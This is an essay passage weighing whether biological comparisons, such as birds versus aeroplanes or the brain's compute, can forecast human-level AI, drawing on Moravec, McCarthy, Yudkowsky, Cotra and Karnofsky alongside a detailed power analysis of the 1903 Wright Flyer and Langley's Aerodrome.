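In his 1900 letter, Wilbur connected wing warping with buzzards, which he had seen recover from gusts by twisting their wingtips in opposite directions. The twist turned the bird into "an animated windmill". In another of his accounts, retold in Flying magazine, the birds were pigeons. Orville later said he could think of nothing original that he and Wilbur had learned from birds. He said that learning the secret of flight from a bird was "a good deal like learning the secret of magic from a magician", because people notice the trick only once they know what to look for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989) presents both brothers' statements.

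Wilbur's letter is better evidence of where the idea came from, since he wrote it within a year of flying the kite and Orville spoke years later. But Wilbur may already have known what to look for in birds. He had read a book by the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey that described how birds move their wings, and other inventors had already proposed twisting the wings of aircraft. He worked out how to build such a wing in his bicycle shop, not by watching birds. He had absent-mindedly twisted the long cardboard box from an inner tube and pictured its top and bottom as the wings of a biplane.

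The brothers learned more from birds through Lilienthal's work. In his 1889 book, *Bird Flight as the Basis of Aviation*, he showed that a curved wing lifts better than a flat one and tabulated the difference. The Wrights' measurements confirmed the advantage of curved wings but gave markedly different values, especially at small angles.

| Part of the invention | Where the Wrights got it | What birds contributed |
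|---|---|---|
| Fixed wings, with thrust from something else | George Cayley, who separated lift from thrust around 1800 | Little, as Cayley had turned away from imitating them |
| Curved wings | Lilienthal | The model |
| Light, stiff biplane frame | Bridge trusses, which Chanute had adapted for gliders | Nothing |
| Wing shapes and reliable lift figures | The wind tunnel | Nothing directly |
| Control of roll | Warping | Probably the idea, but not the mechanism |
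| Control of pitch | A movable surface in front of the wings | Nothing |
| Control of heading | Glider trials | Nothing |
| Propeller | Their own wing tables | Nothing |

Birds proved that flight was possible and probably suggested the curved wing and the twisted wing. The Wright brothers worked out most of the rest by testing machines and thinking about the results, including how the centre of pressure moves, why wing warping needs a rudder and how a propeller works. None of these discoveries came from measuring a bird's strength, and nobody could have predicted from a bird when people would make them.

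The Wrights also succeeded without a full theory of flight. Culick points out that they never wrote down equations for how an aircraft rotates, and thinks this is probably why they mistakenly put the horizontal control surface in front.

### McCarthy's reply to Moravec

The corresponding view of AI is that researchers lack ideas more than computing power. John McCarthy expressed this view to Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (May 1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, on computers a billion times as powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec thought necessary. McCarthy also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough.

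McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. At 160 seconds for each of 1,000 operations, a PDP-10 should do everything the brain does with one picture in about 44 hours. A newer computer, the KL-10, would need about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If researchers lacked only speed, McCarthy argued, they should be able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture, just very slowly. They could not, and he called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions already existed for most AI problems "simply false".

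This is a strong reply to the claim that the methods already existed and only needed faster machines. It is a weaker reply to Moravec's idea that faster machines help people find the methods, because a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot try many methods. McCarthy allowed for this, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase". Nobody has achieved human-level intelligence on a PDP-10, and computer vision eventually needed both much faster machines and better ways of training neural networks.

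McCarthy also argued that AI researchers shouldn't favour neural networks just because animals have them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". The propeller, for example, works for aircraft but didn't evolve in flying animals. His logic was sound, but the design found in animals did work for AI, and today's leading systems are neural networks.

### Yudkowsky's three unknowns

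In December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, published a long essay against Cotra's report and its predecessors. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues first with an imaginary Moravec. In 1988, the real Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. His forecast for 2010 was right about hardware, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's explanation would be that Moravec had counted the compute needed to run a mind but not to train one. Yudkowsky thought the problem was more fundamental.

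1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can graph the growth of hardware. They have no comparable graph of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of knowledge requires.
3. The brain does not fill the gap. It shows how much computation was enough for a design that evolution found, and engineers will use a different design.
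4. Being ignorant of any one of the three is enough to spoil the forecast.

In symbols, AI arrives in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the available compute, K is what people know and R is the compute they need when they know that much. Yudkowsky accepts that C rises and that R falls as knowledge grows, so the two must meet eventually. He therefore thinks it is possible to predict that AI will come, but not when.

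How much this matters depends on how uncertain R is. Cotra's forecast can tolerate an error of a factor of ten, but an error of a factor of ten billion would move her date by 25 to 40 years. Flight suggests a worse possibility, in which more of a resource can't make up for missing knowledge. Better propellers reduced the power an aeroplane needed by a calculable amount, but no increase in engine power would have been enough while nobody knew how to balance the machine.

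Cotra replied that her model already includes growing knowledge, by assuming that algorithmic progress halves the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky answered that this rate implies researchers with the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much compute. He thought this was plainly false, because the methods that made large neural networks trainable had barely begun to appear in 2006.

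Chess gives some evidence for each side. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped with Cotra's report, compared old and new chess programs in a discussion collected by Astral Codex Ten. Modern methods would have let someone win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. But he also found that the old methods could not realistically reach the standard of 2015 with any amount of compute. Compute and knowledge can substitute for each other at a steady rate while the old method still works, but more compute barely helps once that method reaches its limits.

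Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought new methods would probably learn more efficiently. Events so far have been closer to his expectation. The three unknowns don't imply an earlier date, since R could as easily be higher than a forecaster thinks as lower.

### The brain's 20 watts

The third premise needs the most support, and Yudkowsky defends it with a comparison. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If matching the brain's use of a resource were a good way to predict when AI will arrive, forecasters could have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction would be absurd, so he concludes that the method doesn't work for computation either.

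One objection is that computation has more to do with intelligence than electricity does. Yudkowsky replies that the energy version looks sillier only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, or how the first human-level AI will use it, and "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He expects the differences in computation to be just as large, partly because neurons work in parallel and fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips can perform billions of sequential steps a second.

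The comparison shows that a brain and a machine can share a resource without needing similar amounts of it, but not that this is true of every resource. There was good reason to care about power in flight, because birds and aeroplanes both have to overcome drag to stay level, and the same formula gives the power each needs. Cotra's method needs a similar reason to care about computation, and whether one exists is disputed.

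Yudkowsky mentions aeroplanes only to show that dates are hard to predict. People foresaw heavier-than-air flight but not its arrival in 1903, and some said two years beforehand that it was fifty years away. He does not base this argument on birds. Scott Alexander, explaining the essay, added that aeroplanes do not fly by flapping their wings. That remark alone does not answer Kokotajlo, because an aeroplane can fly without flapping and still need about as much power for its weight as a bird.

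### Predicting spaceships from the size of ships

Alexander gives a better example, in which a Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist uses its size as an anchor. In 1858 the longest ship, the *Great Eastern*, measured about 200 metres, and ships had been doubling in length roughly every 18 years. Alexander lets the scientist be wrong by a factor of ten and put the Moon's width at 350 kilometres, which is 1,750 times the ship's length. Reaching that size would take 10.8 doublings, or 194 years, so the scientist would expect spaceships in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to get that date.

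The Victorian scientist's mistake is to extrapolate something easy to measure when the real obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a suitable rocket. Alexander thinks one could accuse Cotra of the same mistake. Her answer is that enough compute can make up for ignorance, because with an absurd amount of it, researchers could rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better ideas then only reduce the compute needed for a task that is already possible, which her model counts as algorithmic progress. Alexander gives the Victorian a similar defence, that people could stand a long enough ship on end and climb it into space, so engineers are only looking for a more efficient method.

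The example is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because the brain's computation probably has a great deal to do with human intelligence, whereas the Moon's size has nothing to do with why it stays in space. But even if AI needs a lot of compute, it may not need as much as a brain or evolution used. Rerunning evolution, like climbing the ship, gives only an upper limit, and such a high limit is little help in predicting when someone will find a better way.

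## The view that biology gives only a rough range

The brain's computing speed might be worth knowing even if it doesn't reveal the year of human-level AI. On a middle view, a biological figure narrows the possibilities because engineers usually get within a few orders of magnitude of nature, but it doesn't mark the level at which machines start to work. Forecasters who hold this view can account for this gap by widening their error bars. Scott Alexander came close to this view in Astral Codex Ten's explainer. He could not find a rule in the comparisons he saw, but they made the method seem less mystical to him.

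Cotra needed some version of this idea because she had to use the speed of a brain to estimate the speed of a program that does similar work.

### Comparing evolved and designed machines

Her figure for the brain came from a colleague, Joe Carlsmith. In *New report on how much computational power it takes*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he says he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

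To judge how far AI software might fall short of a brain, Cotra looked at how other machines compare with their natural counterparts. *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*, a set of notes that Alexander attributes to Paul Christiano, mostly compares the energy or mass that a machine and its counterpart need for a given level of performance.

| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Machine's result |
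|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Fast-growing water plant | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Plant that turns electricity into liquid fuel | Liver | Time to repay the energy spent making it | 100 times worse |
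| V100 computer chip | Brain | Calculation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Energy spent making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Moving machines | Moving animals | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing widens the gap by another factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gaps to be larger and to vary more.

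In Daniel Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview, Cotra explains how she got from such comparisons to a single number. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones. But a transformative model does not have to do everything a brain does, which she thought would save about one order. The net penalty is a factor of ten:

10^15 × 100 ÷ 10 = 10^16 FLOP per second

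When Filan asked how blind evolution could beat clever engineers, she replied that a small fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a century, while eyes have had far longer to evolve. She expected machines to keep catching up, so the penalty applies only to the methods of 2020.

Cotra also compared AI systems directly with animals. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she found it about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander did not know what this meant, since the two do such different things. Cotra used such comparisons only to rule out enormous errors. She argued that the AI of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as a fruit fly if her training estimates were ten orders of magnitude too low, and should have matched primates or large birds if they were ten orders too high. This check is too coarse to distinguish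 a tenfold penalty from a thousandfold one.

The size of the penalty matters because it enters her formula twice. A model that runs ten times faster also has about ten times as many parameters, and the number of training examples grows as the parameters to the power 0.8. Training compute therefore rises by

10 × 10^0.8 ≈ 63

Each factor of ten in training compute shifts her forecast by two and a half to four years, so the penalty delays it by roughly four to seven years. If she had applied the full thousandfold gap at the top of Christiano's usual range to AI, the date would have moved by another 9 to 14 years.

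Christiano acknowledges that his figures are rough. For solar panels, he converted a price of about $1 per watt into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a panel has to run for 20,000 hours, or 4,000 days with five hours of strong sun each, to repay its cost. By comparison, the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. But most of a panel's price pays for things other than energy, and he thought this kind of conversion might make evolution look up to ten times better than it should.

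Some of the other entries are less reliable. For the kidney, he assumed that it uses energy in proportion to its mass, which gives half a watt, against an average of 170 watts for dialysis. But kidneys are unusually active and use something like 7% of a resting body's energy, or about 6 watts, which reduces the gap from 340 times to about 30. For fuel storage, he calculated 20,000 hours for the machine and 12 for the liver, a gap of more than 1,000 times, but his table gives 100. He shows no working for moving machines. He mentions flight only in a list of things he would like to look at, with one comparison of size. The smallest drone he found was 40 millimetres across, and the smallest flying insect was 0.15 millimetres.

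The entry for computing also depends on how much computation the brain does, which is the quantity Cotra wanted to adjust. Christiano assumed that a brain does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, which makes it 300 times as efficient as the V100 before he corrects for differences in precision and communication. That factor would be only 3 if the brain does 10^13 FLOP per second, and 30,000 if it does 10^17.

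A harder problem is that Christiano measured energy, mass and cost, whereas Cotra's penalty applies to the number of operations a program performs. The electricity a dialysis machine uses has no obvious connection to the number of operations a program needs to write a contract. The penalty carries over to operations only if engineers trail evolution by a similar factor on almost anything both have tried to improve.

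In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a researcher who defended Cotra's method called this "kind of a crazy argument", but still preferred it to the alternatives because people had tried the reasoning in a few cases where they knew the answer and it "kinda sorta works". The researcher also sketched a possible justification. Evolution and engineers both search through huge numbers of possible designs. As long as both are far from the best design, the quality of what they find may depend mostly on how much they have searched, whatever the machine is for. In that case, the gap between evolved and engineered designs should be about the same in every field at any given time, and close at about the same rate.

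Christiano's historical figures count against the second prediction. He estimated that chips' calculation per watt increased tenfold every five years. The raw performance of cameras improved by a factor of 10 to 100 in about 25 years, and solar panels took around 50 years to become 100 times cheaper. Because these fields were improving at different speeds, the gap found in 2020 was specific to that date. A forecaster who made the same comparison in 2000 would have found chips far behind brains and applied a much larger penalty to AI.

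### Bounding the date

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that AI would almost certainly not come from the brute-force training run she describes, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Researchers might lack suitable training data, for example, or find a method that needs far less of it. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are sure to matter, whereas climate modelers try to include every major influence on temperature.

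He valued the anchors because they made some dates hard to defend. He asked how much compute would be affordable by a given year and how surprised he would be if nobody had built transformative AI by then.

| By | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable | Compute he expected to be affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough, if one of the lower anchors is right |
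| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Enough to train a model ten times the size of a brain on very long tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | As much as all animals in history have used |

These probabilities are judgements informed by the anchors. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" to reach 2060 without transformative AI, which would normally mean a 60% to 65% probability of its arriving by then. He lowered this to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

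The logic of an upper bound is simple. If researchers know one route to AI and will be able to afford it in year t₁, and other routes might become affordable in years t₂, t₃ and so on, then AI arrives in

t = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, ...) ≤ t₁

Karnofsky was not troubled by the objection that AI would probably arrive by a different route from the one in the model, because unknown routes can only bring the date forward. Vanessa Kosoy, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, applied the same reasoning to the brain. She argued that if researchers quickly find the best method for whatever compute they have, they will match the brain when they reach its level of compute, or sooner if the brain does not use the best method.

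Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his essay against Cotra's report. The inequality holds only if the first route leads to AI, and he thought that assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If so, t₁ is infinite, and knowing what the first route would cost gives no bound. Kosoy's version has the same weakness, because it assumes that researchers find the right method soon after they can afford to run it.

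Karnofsky replied that the exact design did not have to work. He thought something not too different was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it, and he rewrote Yudkowsky's verdict as "tentative and probably true". He also judged Moravec's forecast less harshly than Yudkowsky did. Most people in 1988 thought human-level AI was nowhere close, so Karnofsky, who expected transformative AI around 2060, found a forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive by comparison. By this standard, a date that is wrong by decades can still be useful if it corrects a worse assumption.

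Karnofsky has so far been closer to the truth about the design. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective finds that by 2026 models had kept improving roughly as the scaling trends predicted, without a change of paradigm. Its main qualification is that from about 2024 developers also improved models by letting them compute for longer before answering, so the later systems are not an exact test of Yudkowsky's prediction. But a bound that held for neural networks does not show that bounds from biology hold in general. Maxim's steam-powered machine could already leave the ground, so a forecaster could not have bounded the date of controlled flight by working out when Maxim could afford a bigger engine.

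Yudkowsky's doubt about the design was also in tension with his expectation that AI would come sooner than Cotra forecast. He imagined Open Philanthropy objecting that if her route might never work, her date could just as well be too early, and he granted that this objection was partly right.

For readers who insisted on using biology, he offered a range within which the computation needed to produce a mind falls as methods improve. The upper end is the computation needed to repeat evolution, which he put at about 10^43 operations, and the lower end is the computation needed to run one brain. In 1960, rerunning evolution might have been the known method that required the least computation. By 2021, researchers could train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. He estimated that this had brought the requirement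 ten orders of magnitude closer to that of a single brain, and he expected new methods to bring it closer still, though he called both ends of the range bad anchors.

A brain's compute is not a firm lower limit either. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires. The brain's hardware could therefore be more efficient, and he argued that its software probably could be too. Karnofsky would not bet on AI software becoming more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the next few decades, but he did not rule it out.

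### Four flyers

Flight is an obvious test of the claim that engineers achieve performance close to nature's. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* gives it as the first example of a problem that both evolution and engineers have solved, though that project has no overall results yet. The table compares three aircraft with a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that migrates from Alaska to Australia and New Zealand. The figures in the energy column use the flyer's total mass, including fuel.

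| Flyer | Energy to move 1 kg by 1 km | Speed | Longest flight | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-tailed godwit | About 2 kJ | 50 km/h | 11 days | None |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 17 to 50 kJ | 50 km/h | 59 seconds | One pilot |
| Boeing 747-400 | About 1.6 kJ | 900 km/h | About 15 hours | About 400 passengers |
| Camera drone, 249 grams | About 15 kJ | 40 km/h | 34 minutes | A camera |

The energy figure for the Wright Flyer is converted from an estimate by AI Impacts, and the other three are approximate calculations. In 2022, a young godwit flew about 13,560 kilometres without landing. If it set out at 370 grams and burned 180 grams of fat containing 39 megajoules per kilogram, it used about 7 megajoules to carry an average of 280 grams that distance. On a flight of 13,400 kilometres, the airliner burns about 160 tonnes of fuel and has an average mass of 320 tonnes. The drone, a DJI Mini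 4 Pro, can fly 18 kilometres on a battery that holds 68 kilojoules. Its figure excludes the energy a power station loses in generating the electricity.

The godwit and the airliner use nearly the same energy per kilogram, in line with AI Impacts' earlier result for the 747, the albatross and the monarch butterfly. The airliner is 18 times as fast, but the godwit stays up about 18 times as long. If only the load counts, the airliner wins, using about 13 kilojoules per kilogram of passenger per kilometre, because the godwit carries only itself. If smallness matters, insects win by a factor of hundreds. An engineer who wants to carry passengers across an ocean and one who wants to watch a field for a week would therefore disagree about whether people have caught up with birds.

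The table also shows that the age of a technology matters. The Wright Flyer, the first aeroplane, used between 8 and 25 times as much energy as the godwit for the same work, or about one order of magnitude more. By AI Impacts' estimate, the Wrights' later Model B needed 8 to 28 kilojoules, and the airliner closed the rest of the gap. Size also matters. The drone is a century younger than the Flyer but uses about seven times as much energy as the bird, partly because it stays up on small rotors instead of a wing.

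### Running robots and insect-sized flyers

Engineers seem to have good enough parts for running robots, but the robots still run much worse than animals. In a 2024 review in *Science Robotics*, Samuel Burden and colleagues examined why. They gathered data from dozens of earlier studies, as CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024) reports. According to the abstract, reproduced in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*, animals are ahead in agility, range and robustness.

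Burden and colleagues then compared the natural and engineered versions of a runner's five subsystems, which are power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered version was as good or better. They concluded that animals outrun robots because their parts work together better. Burden writes in the University of Washington's *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024) that the advantage "must be something about how the parts assemble into the whole".

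They reached this conclusion by elimination, so it is less secure than the comparison of parts. Their measures of the parts might have missed something that running depends on. But the result is a problem for anyone who forecasts from components. A roboticist who waited for motors to match muscle would now have those motors, but not a robot that runs like a cheetah. Likewise, a computer as fast as a brain is only one part of a thinking machine. The result also depends on terrain, since any car outruns a cheetah on a road. Kaushik Jayaram, a co-author, limited his disappointment to "locomotion in natural environments".

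Very small flyers are further behind. In 2025, engineers at MIT demonstrated a 750-milligram flapping robot that hovered for 1,000 seconds, but it drew its electricity through a wire. Most earlier robots under a gram had managed less than ten seconds. The same year, a team at Berkeley flew a 21-milligram robot, less than a centimetre across, without a wire. It had no power source on board either. An external magnetic field drove its rotor, so it could fly only where the field was strong enough.

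A monarch butterfly weighs about half a gram, less than the MIT robot, and migrates thousands of kilometres on nectar and its own fat. Engineers can build wings and motors at this scale, but it is hard to make a battery and its electronics light enough to lift. No single ratio describes the gap, because a robot that depends on a wire has no range of its own to compare with the butterfly's.

### Which comparisons people make

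That missing ratio points to a bias in the evidence. People can only measure how much worse a machine is than its natural counterpart once the machine works, so the sample leaves out the largest gaps. Christiano noticed this with artificial organs. Many would be useless to a patient if they were a hundred times less efficient than natural ones, so few people try to build such organs. He left out most of the liver's functions because nobody understands them well enough to copy them, and he worried that the same might be true of exactly the hardest things biology does.

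The bias is serious for a forecast because human-level AI did not yet exist in 2020. Christiano's sample helps to estimate how inefficient a working machine will be, but Cotra needed to know how much compute developers would have by the time one first worked. The two answers are close only if machines start to work soon after engineers have the resources to build an inefficient version.

The other bias comes from choosing the measure after seeing the result. Solar panels are either ten times better than plants or 10,000 times worse, depending on whether one compares the sunlight they capture or the time they take to repay their cost. For cameras, Christiano first combined power, speed and precision by multiplying the gaps, which put a good sensor four to five orders of magnitude behind the eye. He then reduced the gap to three or four, because the eye does not achieve its best figures for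 colour, sharpness and speed at once. Both choices are defensible, and someone who wanted a particular answer could have stopped at either.

Choosing the measure in advance would help, but is difficult for AI. In the *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* discussion, the researcher defending Cotra's method asked why one should compare the sizes of a brain and a network when one could compare the compute each uses in learning. The researcher also wanted more cases, more careful estimates and a repeat of the exercise for machines from 1950 or 2000, and called the existing support for a constant gap "very small and fragile".

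The sample does support a claim about machines that already work. In their early decades, they commonly need 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts for the same performance, and much more energy to manufacture. With long development, the gap in operating energy can close, as it did for large aircraft, or reverse, as it did for the capture of sunlight. Cotra's factor of ten lies within this range, but so do quite different values. If AI software could be anywhere from ten times more efficient than the brain to a thousand times less efficient, the computing speed it needs spans four orders of magnitude. In her formula, that becomes about seven orders of magnitude in training compute, or 18 to 29 years.

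## Was engine power what held flight back before 1903?

Flight, unlike AI in 2020, has a finished machine to measure. The Wrights recorded enough about their 1903 aeroplane to calculate how much power it needed and how much its engine supplied. Other inventors of the time tried to fly with far more power than the Wrights did, or with none.

The claim that engines held flight back could mean that power was sufficient, so anyone with a strong enough engine would soon have flown. It could mean only that power was necessary, so nobody could have flown with the engines of earlier decades. Kokotajlo makes a third claim, that flight came in the 1900s, rather than ten or twenty years earlier or later, because engines became good enough then.

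### The Flyer's power budget

The Wright Flyer weighed 750 pounds (340 kilograms) with its pilot. According to Wright and Wright, it moved over the ground at 10 feet per second on its first flight, against a wind of more than 35 feet per second. Its airspeed was therefore at least 45 feet per second (13.7 metres per second).

The drag is less certain. A sceptical forum post, *The much celebrated 66% efficiency of the 1903 propellers not confirmed*, cites a March 1903 note in which the brothers planned for 90 pounds (400 newtons) of thrust at 24 miles per hour. With 400 newtons of drag, a 340 kg machine has a lift-to-drag ratio of 8.3, which may be a little high. The engineer Kevin Kochersberger gives a ratio of 7 for the Wrights' 1902 glider in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, a talk about building and flying a replica in 2003. But the Flyer stayed within a few feet of the ground,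 where a wing creates less drag for the same lift, so 400 newtons is a reasonable estimate.

The power needed to push the Flyer along was

400 N × 13.7 m/s = 5,480 watts

With propellers that were 66% efficient and driving chains that lost about 5% of the power, the engine had to supply

5,480 ÷ (0.66 × 0.95) = 8,740 watts

The Wright brothers' 1903 engine gave about 12 horsepower, or 9,000 watts, which left 3% to spare. According to the engine designer Leonard Hobbs in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), the horsepower figure comes from a 1904 test in which Orville turned the same propellers with an engine of known power and calculated that they had taken 12.05 horsepower.

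Wind-tunnel tests of replica propellers a century later measured an efficiency closer to 75%. That would lower the requirement to 7,700 watts and raise the margin to 14%, but the Flyer's maximum climb rate would still have been less than 30 centimetres per second. Small design changes would have used up either margin. Each row below changes one thing and otherwise keeps the Wrights' figures.

| Machine | Engine power needed |
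|---|---|
| The Flyer as flown | 8.7 kW |
| Lift-to-drag ratio of 7 instead of 8.3 | 10.4 kW |
| Chains that lose 20% instead of 5% | 10.4 kW |
| Propellers that are 50% efficient, like Maxim's or Langley's | 11.5 kW |
| Half the lift-to-drag ratio | 17.5 kW |
| *Power available after the first minute* | *9.0 kW* |

The chains worried the brothers. A few weeks before the flights, Chanute told them that designers usually allowed 20% for losses in transmission, which was more than their whole surplus. They hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on either side, measured how much extra weight it took to lift one side, and again got a loss of 5%. The propellers mattered at least as much. In a press release from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Robert Ash, who managed tests of Wright replicas, said the 1903 flight was not possible without the brothers' propeller designs, and the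 calculation supports him.

A machine with half the Flyer's lift-to-drag ratio would have needed about 23 horsepower, more than the Wrights' engine could supply even when cold. According to the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers National Memorial*, the engine reached 15.76 horsepower in its first 15 seconds and fell to 11.81 after several minutes. The brothers did not get 25 horsepower from an engine of the same size until about 1906.

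The lack of spare power also showed at take-off. On 17 December 1903, the Flyer left level ground helped by a wind of 24 to 27 miles per hour. The next spring, near Dayton, the brothers tried a new machine in a wind of 3 or 4 miles per hour with an engine that was running badly, and it slid off the end of its track without rising. Kochersberger's replica made only a very short flight on the centenary.

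However, the Wrights did not have the best engine available in 1903. Late in 1902, they had asked manufacturers for a motor of 8 horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds. One firm offered a 135-pound motor that it rated at 8 horsepower, but the brothers suspected from its dimensions that the rating was too high. They built their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. It had no proper carburettor. Petrol ran into an open-ended can through which the engine drew its air. Orville later wrote that an engine of that size should have given them more than twice the power.

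Even so, the Flyer's engine gave 50% more power than the Wrights had planned for. They used the surplus to strengthen the wings and other parts, letting the total weight rise from a planned 550 pounds to 750. The Flyer was short of power partly because they had chosen to make it sturdier, which is a small example of the trade between power and design that Kokotajlo describes.

Power also did not determine how long the flights lasted. In the first, the machine rose and dipped erratically, then darted into the ground after 12 seconds. Culick calculates that any disturbance in pitch doubled in about half a second, barely longer than a person takes to react.

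### Langley's better engine

Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine several times as powerful as the Wrights' and failed. In 1898, the US War Department gave him $50,000 to build the Aerodrome A, a machine meant to carry a pilot. Linda Hall Library puts its weight with a pilot at 750 pounds, the same as the Flyer's, although other accounts put it at about 850.

The engine in Langley's aircraft began as a rotary design by Stephen Balzer, a New York engine maker, who never got enough power out of it. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, rebuilt it with fixed cylinders and water cooling. According to *Manned Flight Attempts*, the rebuilt engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed 124 pounds, or about 690 watts per kilogram. The Wrights' engine produced about 140 watts per kilogram, based on the historian Philip Jarrett's figure of 64 kg for its weight without oil or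 water. Google Arts & Culture says Manly's engine had the best power-to-weight ratio in the world until 1906 and could run for up to ten hours.

Langley's engine produced 39 kilowatts, enough to fly even a very inefficient aeroplane. Even if only half of that power had become thrust, it could have overcome 1,400 newtons of drag at the Flyer's speed. A machine of the Flyer's weight could then have stayed up with a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.3, a little over a quarter of the Flyer's. In Kokotajlo's terms, Langley had scaled up the key variable enough that the rest of the problem should have become easy.

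The Aerodrome crashed on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Both times, a catapult on a houseboat launched it over the Potomac with Manly aboard. On the first attempt it dropped into the river, and on the second it broke apart and Manly nearly drowned. Langley blamed the catapult. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces notes from the National Air and Space Museum, puts more of the blame on his decision to enlarge two unpiloted models that had flown in 1896.

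Enlarging a flying machine makes it weaker for its weight. If a designer doubles every length, the weight rises eightfold but the cross-section of each spar rises only fourfold, so every square centimetre of spar bears twice the load. The Wrights met a related problem as boys when they built bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter. The larger ones flew worse because the power needed grew much faster than the size.

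Langley's crashes are strong evidence that engine power was not sufficient for flight. They are weaker evidence that he failed for lack of control, because the machine never flew long enough for Manly to try to steer it. The immediate problem was that the frame could not survive the launch, which a lighter or more powerful engine would not have fixed.

Moravec cited "Langley's steam powered aircraft" to show how hard it is to fly without enough power for the weight, but Langley's steam-powered aircraft were the models, and they flew. The full-size machine that failed had a petrol engine, according to Monash University. Moravec's general point is correct, and the Flyer's narrow margin would have been a good example of it. Langley's experience better illustrates that power alone was not enough.

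The models did contribute to the Wrights' success in another way. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, the historian Tom Crouch says the models helped persuade the brothers that flight was possible when they were deciding whether to take up the problem.

### The rebuilt Aerodrome of 1914

In 1914, the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss took the Aerodrome out of storage and tried to fly it, with the Smithsonian's support. The Wrights had sued Curtiss for infringing their patent, and he hoped to weaken their case by showing that someone else had built a workable aeroplane first. On 28 May, it made a brief hop from Keuka Lake in New York State. The Smithsonian later exhibited it as the first aeroplane capable of flying with a pilot.

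If that had been true, Langley's aeroplane would have been sound, its crashes in 1903 would have been due to bad luck at launch, and the case that power had held flight back would look much stronger. But Curtiss had altered the machine. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* describes how he replaced Langley's flimsy hollow ribs with solid laminated wood, reshaped the propellers to increase thrust, and fitted a new carburettor and ignition. According to The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect*, he also replaced the pair of trim wheels that had steered the original with the wheel, post and shoulder yoke from his own aeroplanes.

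Some of the differences worked against Curtiss. The old engine now gave only about 35 horsepower, two-thirds of its power in 1903. The floats he added for taking off from water raised the weight to about 1,170 pounds and must have increased the drag.

Even so, the rebuilt machine had about 49 watts per kilogram of total mass, nearly twice the Flyer's 26, and it could not gain height or stay up for long. This suggests that its wings and propellers were much less efficient than the Wrights', even after a decade of progress and Curtiss's improvements. When Curtiss's team later fitted an 80-horsepower engine, the pilots could still turn it only a few degrees. The trials show that even an experienced pilot with more power than the Wrights had could do little with this airframe, though they do not prove that an unaltered Aerodrome could never have flown, since nobody tested one.

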